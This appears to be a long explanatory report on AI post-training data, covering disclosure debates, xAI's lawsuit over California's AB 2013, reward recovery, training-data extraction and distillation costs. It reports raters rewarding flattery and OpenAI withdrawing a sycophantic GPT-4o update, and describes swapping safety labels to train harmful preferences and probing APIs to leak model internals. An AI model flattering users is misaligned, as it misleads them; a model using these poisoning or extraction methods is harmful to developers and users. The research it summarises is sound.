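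Companies may also worry that others could misuse their safety data. A comparison about a dangerous request may pair a refusal, which the rater preferred, with a harmful answer. Anyone with an open-weight model could swap the two labels and train the model to prefer the harmful answer. They could also see which dangers the developer had covered, and so where to look for gaps. These risks are a good reason to withhold detailed answers about, say, making weapons, but a poor reason to withhold comparisons about tone or layout. In 2022, Anthropic chose to publish many comparisons about harmful requests in HH-RLHF.

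### xAI's trade-secret argument

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, although the law requires only a high-level summary. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In its request to suspend the law, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI said the law would hand competitors "a roadmap" to how it develops its models. Jacqui Irwin, the state legislator behind the law, had presented it as a way for consumers to compare AI systems.

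xAI's case against California's law on sharing AI training data rests on the US Constitution. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First Amendment, which protects speech, and under the Fifth and Fourteenth. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), xAI argues that the law is too vague and takes valuable property without paying for it.

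Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 5 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI had the right to sue because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But to win its property claim, xAI had to show that the information it would have to disclose was a trade secret, and its argument was too abstract. *When Courts Become the Regulator*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, stresses that the judge denied an emergency request and did not rule that the law is constitutional.

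xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, supports California. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by another supporter of the law, gave 22 July as the deadline for such briefs and expected a ruling later in the year.

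The suit is a weak defence of secrecy about preference data, because it objects to publishing even a summary and doesn't address labelling instructions or comparisons. Hattingh, a commentator at the Institute for Law & AI, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have already released their summaries, which makes it hard to believe that publishing a summary destroys the value of the data. A developer would have a much better argument against publishing the instructions or comparisons, but AB 2013 doesn't require that, and Bernal's ruling doesn't settle whether they are trade secrets.

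### How long the data stays useful to others

Any preference dataset, including HH-RLHF, is less useful for training someone else's model, because it compares answers from one model at one point in time. Lambert says that even for the developer that bought it, data often becomes outdated if the team can't use it in training right away.

Old comparisons are of little use for training new models, which weakens the commercial case for keeping them secret. Meta would give away little by releasing the Llama 2 comparisons now. Small developers would also gain less from the data than they might hope, which weakens one argument for publication. The argument from accountability is unaffected, because someone who wants to know why a particular model flatters its users needs the comparisons used for that model, even if they are useless for training the next one.

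Other post-training data keeps its value for longer. Lambert notes that example answers don't have to come from the model in training. An environment for agents is even easier to reuse, because the new model makes its own attempts and the environment gives feedback on those. In a guide quoted by EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Mercor says specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for post-training one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16% to 27%. Mercor sells such data, so it had an incentive to publicise a good result, but the gain is large.

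Data-labelling vendors can offer standardised datasets to several buyers, according to EconoTimes. It also relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Forbes got the estimate second-hand from two entrepreneurs, who attributed it to executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that these sales power Chinese models and that the US government should use existing law to stop them.

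The founders of two Mercor competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, have also criticised its sales to China, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive replied that Chinese clients bring in less than 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. However, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win Chinese developers as clients.

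So the case for secrecy is strongest for environments, rubrics and example answers, and weakest for old comparisons. This difference weakens the argument for withholding all post-training data on the same grounds.

### The case for disclosure

Companies use preference data to decide how a model should answer questions of taste and judgement. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, while the raters in Cox's report number in the hundreds. If most of those raters come from a few countries or professions, their idea of a polite, cautious or balanced answer may become the standard for everyone. Users can't see that standard or object to it while the data is unpublished. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says nobody knows how well the judgements raters make at work carry over to ordinary users, or whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

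Preference data can also lead a model to learn habits the data's buyer never wanted. According to Lambert, raters are known to give too much weight to the opening of an answer, and they tend to favour long answers, certain layouts and agreement with the user. Some of these biases would be easy to find if the comparisons were published, because a researcher could count how often the longer answer won, or how often the winning answer agreed with a user who was wrong. The finished model may show the same biases, but a researcher couldn't tell from its answers whether the raters, the reward model or the training algorithm introduced them.

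In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably made the problem worse. Users had noticed the flattery within days, but only OpenAI could trace it to the reward.

Secrecy also prevents other researchers from repeating the work. If a company reports that a new training method made its model more honest, an independent team can't rerun the training on the same comparisons to see whether the method or better data caused the improvement. Lambert describes an unaudited gap between a developer's written specification, the data its raters produce and how the model behaves.

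*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, proposes that developers disclose how they chose and trained their raters, how they selected the examples, what kind of feedback they collected and how they checked the quality. A developer could disclose all of this without releasing any user's conversations.

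Publishing the comparisons would let outsiders rule out some explanations for a model's behaviour, which they can't do now. It wouldn't answer every question, because a reward model can learn a pattern that few raters intended, and developers now mix human judgements with AI feedback in unknown proportions.

### Options short of full publication

A developer would lose the least by publishing summary statistics. It could report how many comparisons it used, how many came from models, where the raters lived, how often they agreed and how often the longer answer won. OpenAI published several figures of this kind for InstructGPT. Such figures would help a rival very little, but readers would have to trust that the company had calculated them correctly.

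A developer could publish its instructions on what raters should reward, leaving out sections about unreleased products or dangerous subjects. To see what raters actually rewarded, outsiders would need at least a sample of their comparisons. A random sample of 1,000 would give the share won by the longer answer to within about three percentage points, however large the full collection. The sample has to be random, and a company choosing its own examples might prefer flattering ones, so an independent auditor could draw it. Using only comparisons based on prompts written by contractors would avoid most of the privacy problem. The company could also delay publishing the sample until a newer model had replaced the one the data was for.

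Auditors with "outside-the-box" access could examine the full collection in confidence, including users' conversations and safety data. The Mercor breach is a reason for them to work on the developer's computers rather than take copies away. The public would learn only what the auditors are allowed to report, so the right to publish findings matters as much as the access. Neither an audit nor a sample would let an independent team repeat the training, because that requires the full data.

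## Can the hidden preferences be recovered from a model's answers?

A closed model's preference data helped to shape its answers, which anyone can buy. An outsider might use those answers to reproduce the model's behaviour, infer the reward the developer used, or recover the dataset itself. Behaviour is the easiest to recover because the answers show it, and a student model can imitate a teacher model without anyone knowing why the teacher answers as it does. The reward is harder because it scores every possible answer, including those the model has learned not to write. The dataset is harder still because very different datasets can lead to the same reward, just as different rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

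### The reward implied by a tuned model

With enough information, someone can use a formula to calculate the reward from the tuned model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) instead used the formula to train a model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model.

For a single prompt x, the RLHF objective (reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model) is one average over the answers the model writes:

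$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right gives each answer a weight, which is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β). These weights don't add up to one, but dividing each by their total, Z(x), turns them into probabilities. The division changes the objective only by β log Z(x), which training can't affect. What remains is −β times the divergence between the model in training and the rescaled weights. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore

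$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when someone compares two answers to the same prompt, but it prevents comparisons between answers to different prompts. Rafailov and colleagues note that adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the tuned model. Nobody could tell from the tuned model, for example, whether its reward model scored good poems higher than good proofs.

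An outsider's bigger problem is not knowing π_ref and β. Suppose a tuned model answers a prompt with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. If the reference model wrote each half the time, tuning multiplied the odds of A by nine, and the reward gap is β ln 9, or about 2.2β. That is 0.22 if β is 0.1 and 2.2 if β is 1. If the reference model already wrote A 90% of the time, tuning didn't change the odds and the gap is zero. If it wrote A 99% of the time, tuning lowered the odds of A, so the reward favoured B.

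The last column below applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each gap, to show how often raters would have preferred A.

| Reference model (A/B) | β | Reward gap, A minus B | Raters preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 55% |
| 50/50 | 1 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 90/10 | any | 0 | 50% |
| 99/1 | 1 | −2.4 | 8% |

The tuned model's answers are the same in every row. *REAR* (2026), a paper on adjusting a model's preferences while it is in use, combines the two unknowns into a single modified reward, r + β log π_ref. The tuned model's probabilities depend on that sum, so we can't tell from them how much of it came from the raters and how much from the model's earlier training text.

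Some developers of open models publish an intermediate version as well as the final one. The Allen Institute, for example, has released OLMo 2 as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, so anyone can compare that version with the final model. Companies that sell closed models normally offer only the final version.

The formula also assumes that training reached the best possible model. In practice, training stops earlier, and developers now train a model in several stages with different rewards. The finished model's probabilities reflect a mixture of those rewards, and no single β or reference model accounts for them.

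### What closed services reveal about probabilities

An outsider with black-box access usually sees answers without their probabilities, so even the 90% and 10% in the example would take work to find. For one-word answers, the outsider can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. A thousand samples would give an estimate of the 90% to within about two percentage points. This method doesn't work for longer answers. If a model gives each token it writes a probability of 80%, the probability of a particular 200-token answer is 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10²⁰, so the outsider will almost certainly never see that answer twice.

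Sampling is least informative about behaviour that training suppressed. A habit that raters consistently rejected might survive in one answer in 100,000, so a thousand samples would probably not contain it. An outsider couldn't tell whether tuning had removed the habit or the model had never had it.

Recovering the preferences is easier when a service returns log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token and its most likely alternatives. Several of the strongest models no longer provide them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers must leave out requests for log probabilities whenever the model reasons before it answers. They can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, so they never get log probabilities from it. Some cheaper models in the same family can run without reasoning, which lifts the restriction.

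Anthropic lets customers send Claude requests written for OpenAI's service. According to *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, Anthropic ignores the log probabilities field in these requests and always leaves it empty in the reply. Recent Claude models also accept only the default temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Samples at that default follow the model's own probabilities, so they can be used to estimate them. But another fixed setting excludes the least likely tokens at each step, up to about 1% of the total probability, so some rare answers can never appear.

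By contrast, Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* announced that Gemini would return log probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's forum, one developer reports that the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, although 2.5 Flash does. The post is not a statement of Google's policy.

Companies have reasons to be careful with token probabilities. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used partial probabilities to estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal representation is about 4,096 numbers wide. They estimated that learning such details would cost under $1,000. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the 20 highest token scores can leak information that users would expect to stay hidden, and that an attacker could do better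 than chance with as few as 100 examples. Neither study recovered a reward, and even a complete set of probabilities from the tuned model would leave π_ref and β unknown.

Hidden reasoning also makes the preferences harder to recover, because a reasoning model's final answer depends on the trace it wrote first, which Anthropic omits or summarises. The probability of an answer is an average over all the traces the model might have written, but log probabilities for the visible text would reflect only one of them.

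### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses a reward to produce behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to look for a reward that would explain it. Roboticists have used the technique for years, and several teams have now tried it on language models. These teams all work with models whose reward they already know, so that they can check the result.

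In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned two very small models, with 70 million and 410 million weights, using a reward for avoiding toxic language. For each model, they then paired non-toxic text, as examples of the tuned model's behaviour, with toxic text, as examples of the original's, and trained a scorer to rate the non-toxic text higher. The two scorers correctly sorted 84% and 89% of 500 other sentences, half of which were toxic.

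They also trained fresh models on the recovered rewards and measured how often they produced toxic output on a public test. The smaller model's rate was 12.4% before tuning, 6.7% after tuning with the original reward and 6.2% with the recovered one. The larger model's rates were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3% respectively.

These scores slightly overstate how well the method works. Joselowitz and colleagues knew that toxicity was the target and chose their examples to match, while someone studying a closed model would have to guess what its developer rewarded. The scorer for the larger model also sorted sentences slightly better than the original reward did, so sorting well doesn't show that a scorer matches the original. From 60 scorers saved during one training run, Joselowitz and colleagues singled out eight that performed about equally well but gave quite different scores, with some mainly penalising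 toxic sentences and others mainly rewarding harmless ones.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closer to an outsider's position because their method needs only written answers, not probabilities. For each prompt, they took one answer from the tuned model and four from the model before tuning, then trained a scorer to pick out the tuned model's answer. If the scorer succeeds, its scores reflect how much more likely tuning made each answer, which is the ratio in the reward formula. The unknown Z(x) cancels because all five answers respond to the same prompt.

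They tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, tuned with five different reward models. The recovered scores ranked answers much as the real ones did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match). When comparing two answers, the recovered and real scores favoured the same one 84% to 88% of the time. Results improved with more data, up to about 50,000 pairs. Neither measure depends on the size of the rewards, so the method can do well on both without determining β.

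They also tested how much the earlier model contributes, by training new models to match the tuned one and having GPT-4 compare the results. A score of 50% would mean that GPT-4 preferred each equally often. A model trained only to imitate the tuned model's answers won 38.5% of comparisons, one trained on the recovered reward won 48.1%, and one trained directly on pairs of tuned and untuned answers won 49.6%. In this test, answers from before tuning were therefore valuable even for copying behaviour, but few outsiders can get them for a closed model.

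If an outsider substituted an open-weight model for the missing reference, the scorer would pick up every difference between the two companies' models, including their pretraining data and size, not just the effect of tuning.

Recovering a reward can still be useful to someone with more access. Beigi and colleagues broke their scorer into components. For a reward that encouraged long answers, they found components for padding, restatement and needless caveats. To find these, they needed labelled examples of the bad behaviour, and they say 100 to 500 can be enough. A company could let an auditor try this without sharing any weights by giving black-box access to both the reference model and the finished one.

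Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so a single recovered reward can look more certain than it is. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the toxicity study, calculates a range of plausible rewards instead. This is better for an audit because it shows how uncertain the estimate is. Adding pairs of answers narrows the range, and a wide range for a prompt is a warning not to trust the estimate there. However, the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text. If the real reward has another form, the range can be narrow and still be wrong. The method also needs answers from the model as it was before tuning.

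### From comparisons to principles

Other researchers have looked for written principles instead of a score. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses Anthropic's Constitutional AI by starting with choices between answers and looking for principles that would explain them.

A language model reads each comparison and proposes rules that could explain the choice, such as choosing the more polite answer. The method groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. It then measures how often each remaining rule leads a judging model to the recorded choice, and the most successful rules become the constitution.

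Findeis and colleagues tested this on human comparisons from the AlpacaEval collection, using 65 to find the principles and another 65 to check them. A judging model agreed with the real human choices about as often without the principles as with them, so this test gives little evidence that the principles were the raters' own. The more informative test used the same comparisons with every choice reversed. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without the principles and 66% with them. In a repeat with 324 comparisons for each purpose, agreement rose from 34% to 61%. Chance would give 50%, so the principles captured some of the preferences but left much unexplained. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles. Findeis and colleagues call the result "lossy" and say that other constitutions could fit the same data.

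For closed models, the method's main limitation is that it needs the preference data to start with. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) also needs this data. It uses the inner workings of models to find the concepts that separate preferred answers from rejected ones, so that a developer can catch unwanted lessons in a dataset before training on it. Methods like these would make published preference data far easier to interpret, but they can't substitute for data that hasn't been published.

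### Asking the model which answer it prefers

A simpler method is to show the closed model two answers and ask which is better. Its choices can be useful training data, but they don't reveal the human labels used to train the model.

The labels train the reward model, but customers talk to the assistant. Comparing two answers is a new task for the assistant, and its choice depends on everything it was trained on, including ordinary text and any feedback from other models. The wording of the question can also change its choice. An assistant could pick the shorter answer when asked but still write long answers itself, because raters rewarded length.

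Even a model that judged as its raters did on average would not reproduce their records. Raters often disagree with one another, and the model's verdict can't show who labelled a given pair or whether that person was judging less well than usual. The AlpacaEval tests give a rough idea of the gap. If GPT-4o agreed with 27% and 34% of the reversed choices, it must have agreed with about 73% and 66% of the real ones. Those raters had no known part in training GPT-4o, so the figures measure how well it matches people in general. A more relevant test would compare GPT-4o's verdicts with the labels used to train it, but that requires OpenAI's data.

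### Extracting the training examples

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so it may be possible to extract post-training data directly from a model. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, using models whose developers had published their post-training data. They needed the original examples to tell which outputs were memorised and which were new.

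The researchers chose OLMo 2, for which the Allen Institute released 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples, and Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on public mathematics problems. Their method relies on control over the format that marks out a conversation, which anyone running an open-weight model has. This format usually first appears in post-training, and text that models produce in response to it tends to resemble post-training data.

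Researchers generated a million samples from the 13-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 and looked for the nearest match to each in the real data. Comparing texts letter by letter missed most of the resemblance. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question and its solution but changed the incorrect answer options. This match scored 0.70 on a letter-by-letter measure, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorised text.

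So they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. It scored the same match at 0.99. They counted anything above 0.95 as memorised, a threshold they set after reading examples at different levels. They conservatively estimate that letter-by-letter comparison would have missed at least nine-tenths of what they could extract.

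The amount recovered varied greatly between examples. Problems were easier to recover if they appeared in many versions or resembled text from earlier training. In a smaller check on 1,000 samples, the average best match scored 0.89, so a typical sample fell short of the threshold. A high score doesn't prove that the model memorised an example, because even a newly invented problem of a common school type will have close matches among 939,000 examples.

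A second experiment avoids that doubt by testing whether the extracted data can be used to train a model. Barbero and colleagues trained a smaller OLMo 2 on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with one trained on the original data. The model trained on extracted data averaged 49.7% across eight benchmarks, against 50.9% for the other. It did better on school mathematics (78% against 74%) but much worse at following precise instructions (50% against 66%), perhaps because the extracted set contained too few such examples. The researchers had used Google's Gemini 2.5 to filter and process the extracted examples, which may have improved the results.

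The results for reinforcement learning are more surprising, because that training doesn't require a model to reproduce the problems it is trained on. Open-Reasoner-Zero still repeated some of them word for word, followed by the correct answer. The team then tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 57,000 of the same problems, extracted an equally large set from the tuned model, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the extracted set. The copy did about as well as the first tuned model on four mathematics tests. Extracting problems like these also provides the reward, since anyone who has a question and its correct answer can write a program to check new attempts.

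Barbero and colleagues didn't recover any preference data. OLMo 2's developers used 378,000 preference pairs as well as supervised examples, which are questions with good answers, but the study searched for the supervised examples. It uses "alignment data" to mean any material chosen to steer a model, including mathematics and long documents.

The method doesn't carry over directly to closed models, because the service applies the conversation format itself. Barbero and colleagues think an attacker might be able to imitate the format's markers, but they tested only open models. Even if that worked, the attacker couldn't check the results against the original dataset. The extracted text would therefore be poor evidence of what the company had used, though the retraining experiments suggest it could still be useful for training.

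Barbero and colleagues conclude more broadly that if a teacher model repeats parts of its training data, a student distilled from its output is partly training on that data too. Their experiments support this for open models, where the teacher produced both the questions and the answers. Someone distilling a closed model usually supplies the questions, which probably brings out fewer of the original examples. What passes to the student will mostly be questions and good answers. A preference record also contains a rejected answer, and training has made the teacher less likely to produce answers like it.

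## How is a model trained on another model's answers?

An outsider who can't recover the preference data can still buy the teacher model's answers and train a student model on them, usually by supervised fine-tuning. Researchers also call this method sequence-level distillation.

### The standard method

Say a small company wants a model that helps bookkeepers. It starts by gathering prompts from its own users or public forums, or by having a model write them. It removes near-duplicates. It also removes any prompt that closely resembles a question in the tests it plans to use, because training on such prompts will make the new model's test scores overstate its ability.

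The company then sends every prompt to the teacher and stores the answers, sometimes several per prompt. It throws out refusals and answers that break off halfway. It can also throw out wrong answers when it has a way to check them, such as comparing a final number with a known solution or running tests on code.

Lambert calls filtering the teacher's answers crucial. But *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project that builds open training data for reasoning models, tried numerous ways of checking and filtering answers, and none improved the student significantly. This may be because a wrong answer to a hard problem can still contain pages of sound reasoning. The experiments covered mathematics, code and science, so they are weak evidence about filtering ordinary chat.

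The student is then fine-tuned on each prompt and answer together, but only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. Each adjustment to the student is small, so that it keeps what it learned from text prediction. For OLMo 2, the Allen Institute set the fine-tuning learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, at one-thirtieth of its peak in the original training.

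Finally, the company tests the student on prompts it kept out of the training set. Guha and colleagues chose their recipe using eight benchmarks, and also held back four others until the experiments were over so that they couldn't tune the recipe to those four.

### What the loss rewards

For N prompts x and teacher answers y, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\big(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\big)$$

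Here p_θ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the teacher's answer so far. The penalty is 1.61 if the student gave that token a probability of 20%, and 0.22 if it gave 80%. Training lowers the total penalty by making the teacher's tokens more probable.

A single answer shows the student one choice at each point, but over many similar prompts the choices average out. Suppose the teacher gives each possible next token k a probability q_k and the student gives it p_k. The average penalty is then

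$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term, the entropy of q, measures how varied the teacher's choices are, and training the student can't change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, which training can reduce.

The teacher in the earlier example writes "likely" 60% of the time, "probable" 30% and something else 10%. A student with the same percentages has an average penalty of 0.90. A student that writes "likely" 98% of the time and splits the other 2% evenly has a penalty of 1.85, even though its most common word is the same as the teacher's. As its probability for "probable" approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit. Minimising this loss therefore pushes the student to give some probability to everything the teacher might write.

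The divergence in the other direction, D_KL(p‖q), penalises omissions much less. A student that always wrote "likely" would score only 0.51, because this divergence averages over what the student writes, and the student never writes "probable".

Covering all of the teacher's possible outputs is a good aim if the student is large enough. A small student may be unable to model exactly when the teacher would produce each output, so it has to spread its probability widely to avoid the large penalties. Lambert notes that such students can assign too much probability to outputs the teacher would rarely produce.

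### Why errors build up

In training, the student always continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If the student picks an odd tenth word, it has to continue from text unlike any in its training, which makes another odd choice more likely.

Errors can grow faster than the length of an answer if the student doesn't recover from its mistakes. Suppose the student has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong at any given token, and every token after its first mistake is also wrong. A 100-token answer will then contain about 0.5 wrong tokens on average, and a 1,000-token answer about 48, almost a hundred times as many. If the student recovered at once, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1.

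This is the worst case in a well-known result about machines that imitate experts. For an error rate ε and a length L, total error can grow in proportion to εL². Training on the learner's own attempts can reduce that to εL. Lambert warns that the result is only an analogy for language models. In the result, each action is either right or wrong, but a language model chooses among many acceptable words, and a slightly unusual one often does no harm.

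The standard remedy is on-policy distillation, which uses the teacher's probabilities to score every token the student writes. An outsider normally can't get those probabilities, but can still show the teacher the student's attempts and ask it to correct them. The student then learns from the corrected text rather than from token scores.

### From Self-Instruct to Lion

Cheap copying of this kind spread quickly in early 2023, when Meta's LLaMA gave academics a strong text predictor to start from. They still needed good instructions paired with good answers. Self-Instruct, a method published a few months earlier, could produce these from 175 examples written by people. A language model is given some of the examples, writes new instructions like them, and then answers the new instructions.

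In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) simplified this method and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, as the teacher. The teacher produced 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion weights, took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. The team allowed only academic use of the resulting model, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models.

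Two weeks later, a group of American university researchers trained a model on data that cost them nothing to generate. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes using about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. The users had written the prompts themselves, and many conversations had several turns. The team removed some poor or inappropriate samples, split long conversations and calculated the loss only on ChatGPT's replies. Training the version with 13 billion weights cost about $300.

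Those prices leave out the largest expense, which was training the original LLaMA model. According to LMSYS, training the 7-billion-weight LLaMA took Meta 82,000 processor-hours, while fine-tuning it to make Alpaca took 24.

In both projects, the prompts were fixed before training, whether or not the student already handled them well. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Lion*, instead went looking for the student's weak spots. They began with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and used ChatGPT in three roles:

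1. As the teacher, it answered the instructions, and the student trained on the answers.
2. As a referee, it scored the student's answer and its own answer to each instruction. Because such judges can favour whichever answer comes first, the researchers ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and averaged the scores. They labelled an instruction hard if ChatGPT's answer led by at least one point.
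3. As a generator, it wrote new instructions, half resembling the hard ones and half resembling the easy ones but on rarer subjects. The researchers kept a new instruction only if it didn't overlap too much with an existing one.

The student then trained on the new batch, and the cycle repeated. Three rounds added 6,000 instructions each, bringing the total to 70,000. The hard instructions in the first round leaned towards mathematics and programming, which the original set had covered thinly. The easy ones kept the student from getting worse at what it already did well.

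### Why prompts are now the scarce part

Datasets have grown much larger since then. Lambert puts Alpaca's at about 10 million tokens, Tülu 3's at about 500 million and the third OpenThoughts set at about 10 billion. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, gives 20 billion for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's later open model, and calls a further tenfold increase very reasonable.

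Longer answers account for much of this growth. Alpaca's examples average about 200 tokens, while OpenThoughts examples average more than 8,000 because their answers include long reasoning traces. The number of prompts has risen less, to around a million for a typical fine-tuning set. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part.

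A good answer to almost any prompt now costs a few cents and takes seconds, but good prompts are harder to get. They should resemble what future users will ask, which a company without users has to guess. They also need to be difficult enough for the student model to learn from. A prompt for an agent may need an environment for the agent to act in, especially if the developer wants to reuse the prompt in reinforcement learning.

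Guha and colleagues measured how much the source of the questions matters. They compared 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. They took 31,600 questions from each source, had DeepSeek-R1 answer them and trained the same 7-billion-weight Qwen model on the questions and answers. Students trained on the best source of programming questions averaged 27.5 on programming tests, while those trained on the weakest source listed averaged 7.0. The difference came from the questions, since the teacher was always the same. Some sources had too few questions, so the researchers repeated them to reach 31,600, which may explain part of the gap.

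It made little difference whether people or a model had written the questions. In mathematics, students scored 58.8 with the best model-written set and 58.5 with the best human-written set. Students did better with questions from the best one or two sources than with a mixture of eight or sixteen. Selecting questions that a model had rated as difficult, or that drew long answers, also helped.

A developer who is short of questions can sample many answers to each one. Guha and colleagues found that this could make a dataset at least 16 times as large, with significant gains for the student. The extra answers show the student different ways to solve a problem, but they can't teach it about subjects that none of the questions cover.

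### A worked cost example

Suppose the bookkeeping company has 200,000 prompts and wants a 1,000-token answer to each, and that the service's terms allow this use. The answers would total 200 million tokens. Anthropic lists *Claude Fable 5.2* at $40 per million output tokens, so they would cost $8,000. At $8 per million input tokens, prompts of 100 tokens each would add $160.

OpenAI's price list for its GPT-6 models, which came out before GPT-6.2, shows how much the choice of teacher affects the bill:

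| Teacher | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 200 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $10,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $8,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | $2,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $100 |

Customers who can wait for answers may pay less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists batch processing at half price, and Anthropic gave the same discount on earlier models.

Reasoning can raise the bill much further. According to Anthropic's *extended thinking* guide, customers pay for all the reasoning tokens a model generates, even if they receive only a summary. If Fable 5.2 wrote 4,000 tokens of reasoning before each 1,000-token answer, the company would pay $40,000 for a billion tokens.

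Even that is far below the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller human preference contract. At Lambert's estimate of about $1 to more than $10 per human comparison, the contract would buy at most about 500,000 comparisons and perhaps fewer than 50,000. But those comparisons are people's judgements of the developer's own model, including its mistakes, whereas the $8,000 buys another model's answers, and the student won't learn from them which of its own answers are bad.

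The example also leaves out most of the work. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to settle on their recipe, each with 31,600 examples. If every experiment needed fresh 1,000-token answers at Fable 5.2's price, the answers alone would cost about $1.3 million. A team would probably spend less, because it can reuse many answers and run an open-weight teacher on its own machines, but it would still pay for failed training runs. Testing each version of the student adds to the cost, as does filtering out answers the company has already bought.

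The cost also depends on the size of the dataset. One as large as Olmo 3's would cost about $800,000 at Fable 5.2's price if all 20 billion tokens were output, more than the preference contract. The Allen Institute made synthetic data for Olmo 3 using millions of processor-hours on a government supercomputer and donated cloud credits. Lambert says the team didn't have the equivalent hardware, or really the cash.

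After fine-tuning, a student needs much more work to compete with the best open-weight models. Lambert describes a long process in which the developer generates more data, keeps the student's best attempts and then does extensive reinforcement learning. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning is used to generate answers. The student has to generate these itself, so buying more of the teacher's answers wouldn't help. Developers who do all this get less of their models' final performance from distillation than they did in 2023.

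### Why the strongest teacher is often not the best

The strongest model is not always the best teacher. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Alibaba, produced better students than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 scored higher on their tests. They switched to QwQ for their final dataset of 1.2 million examples.

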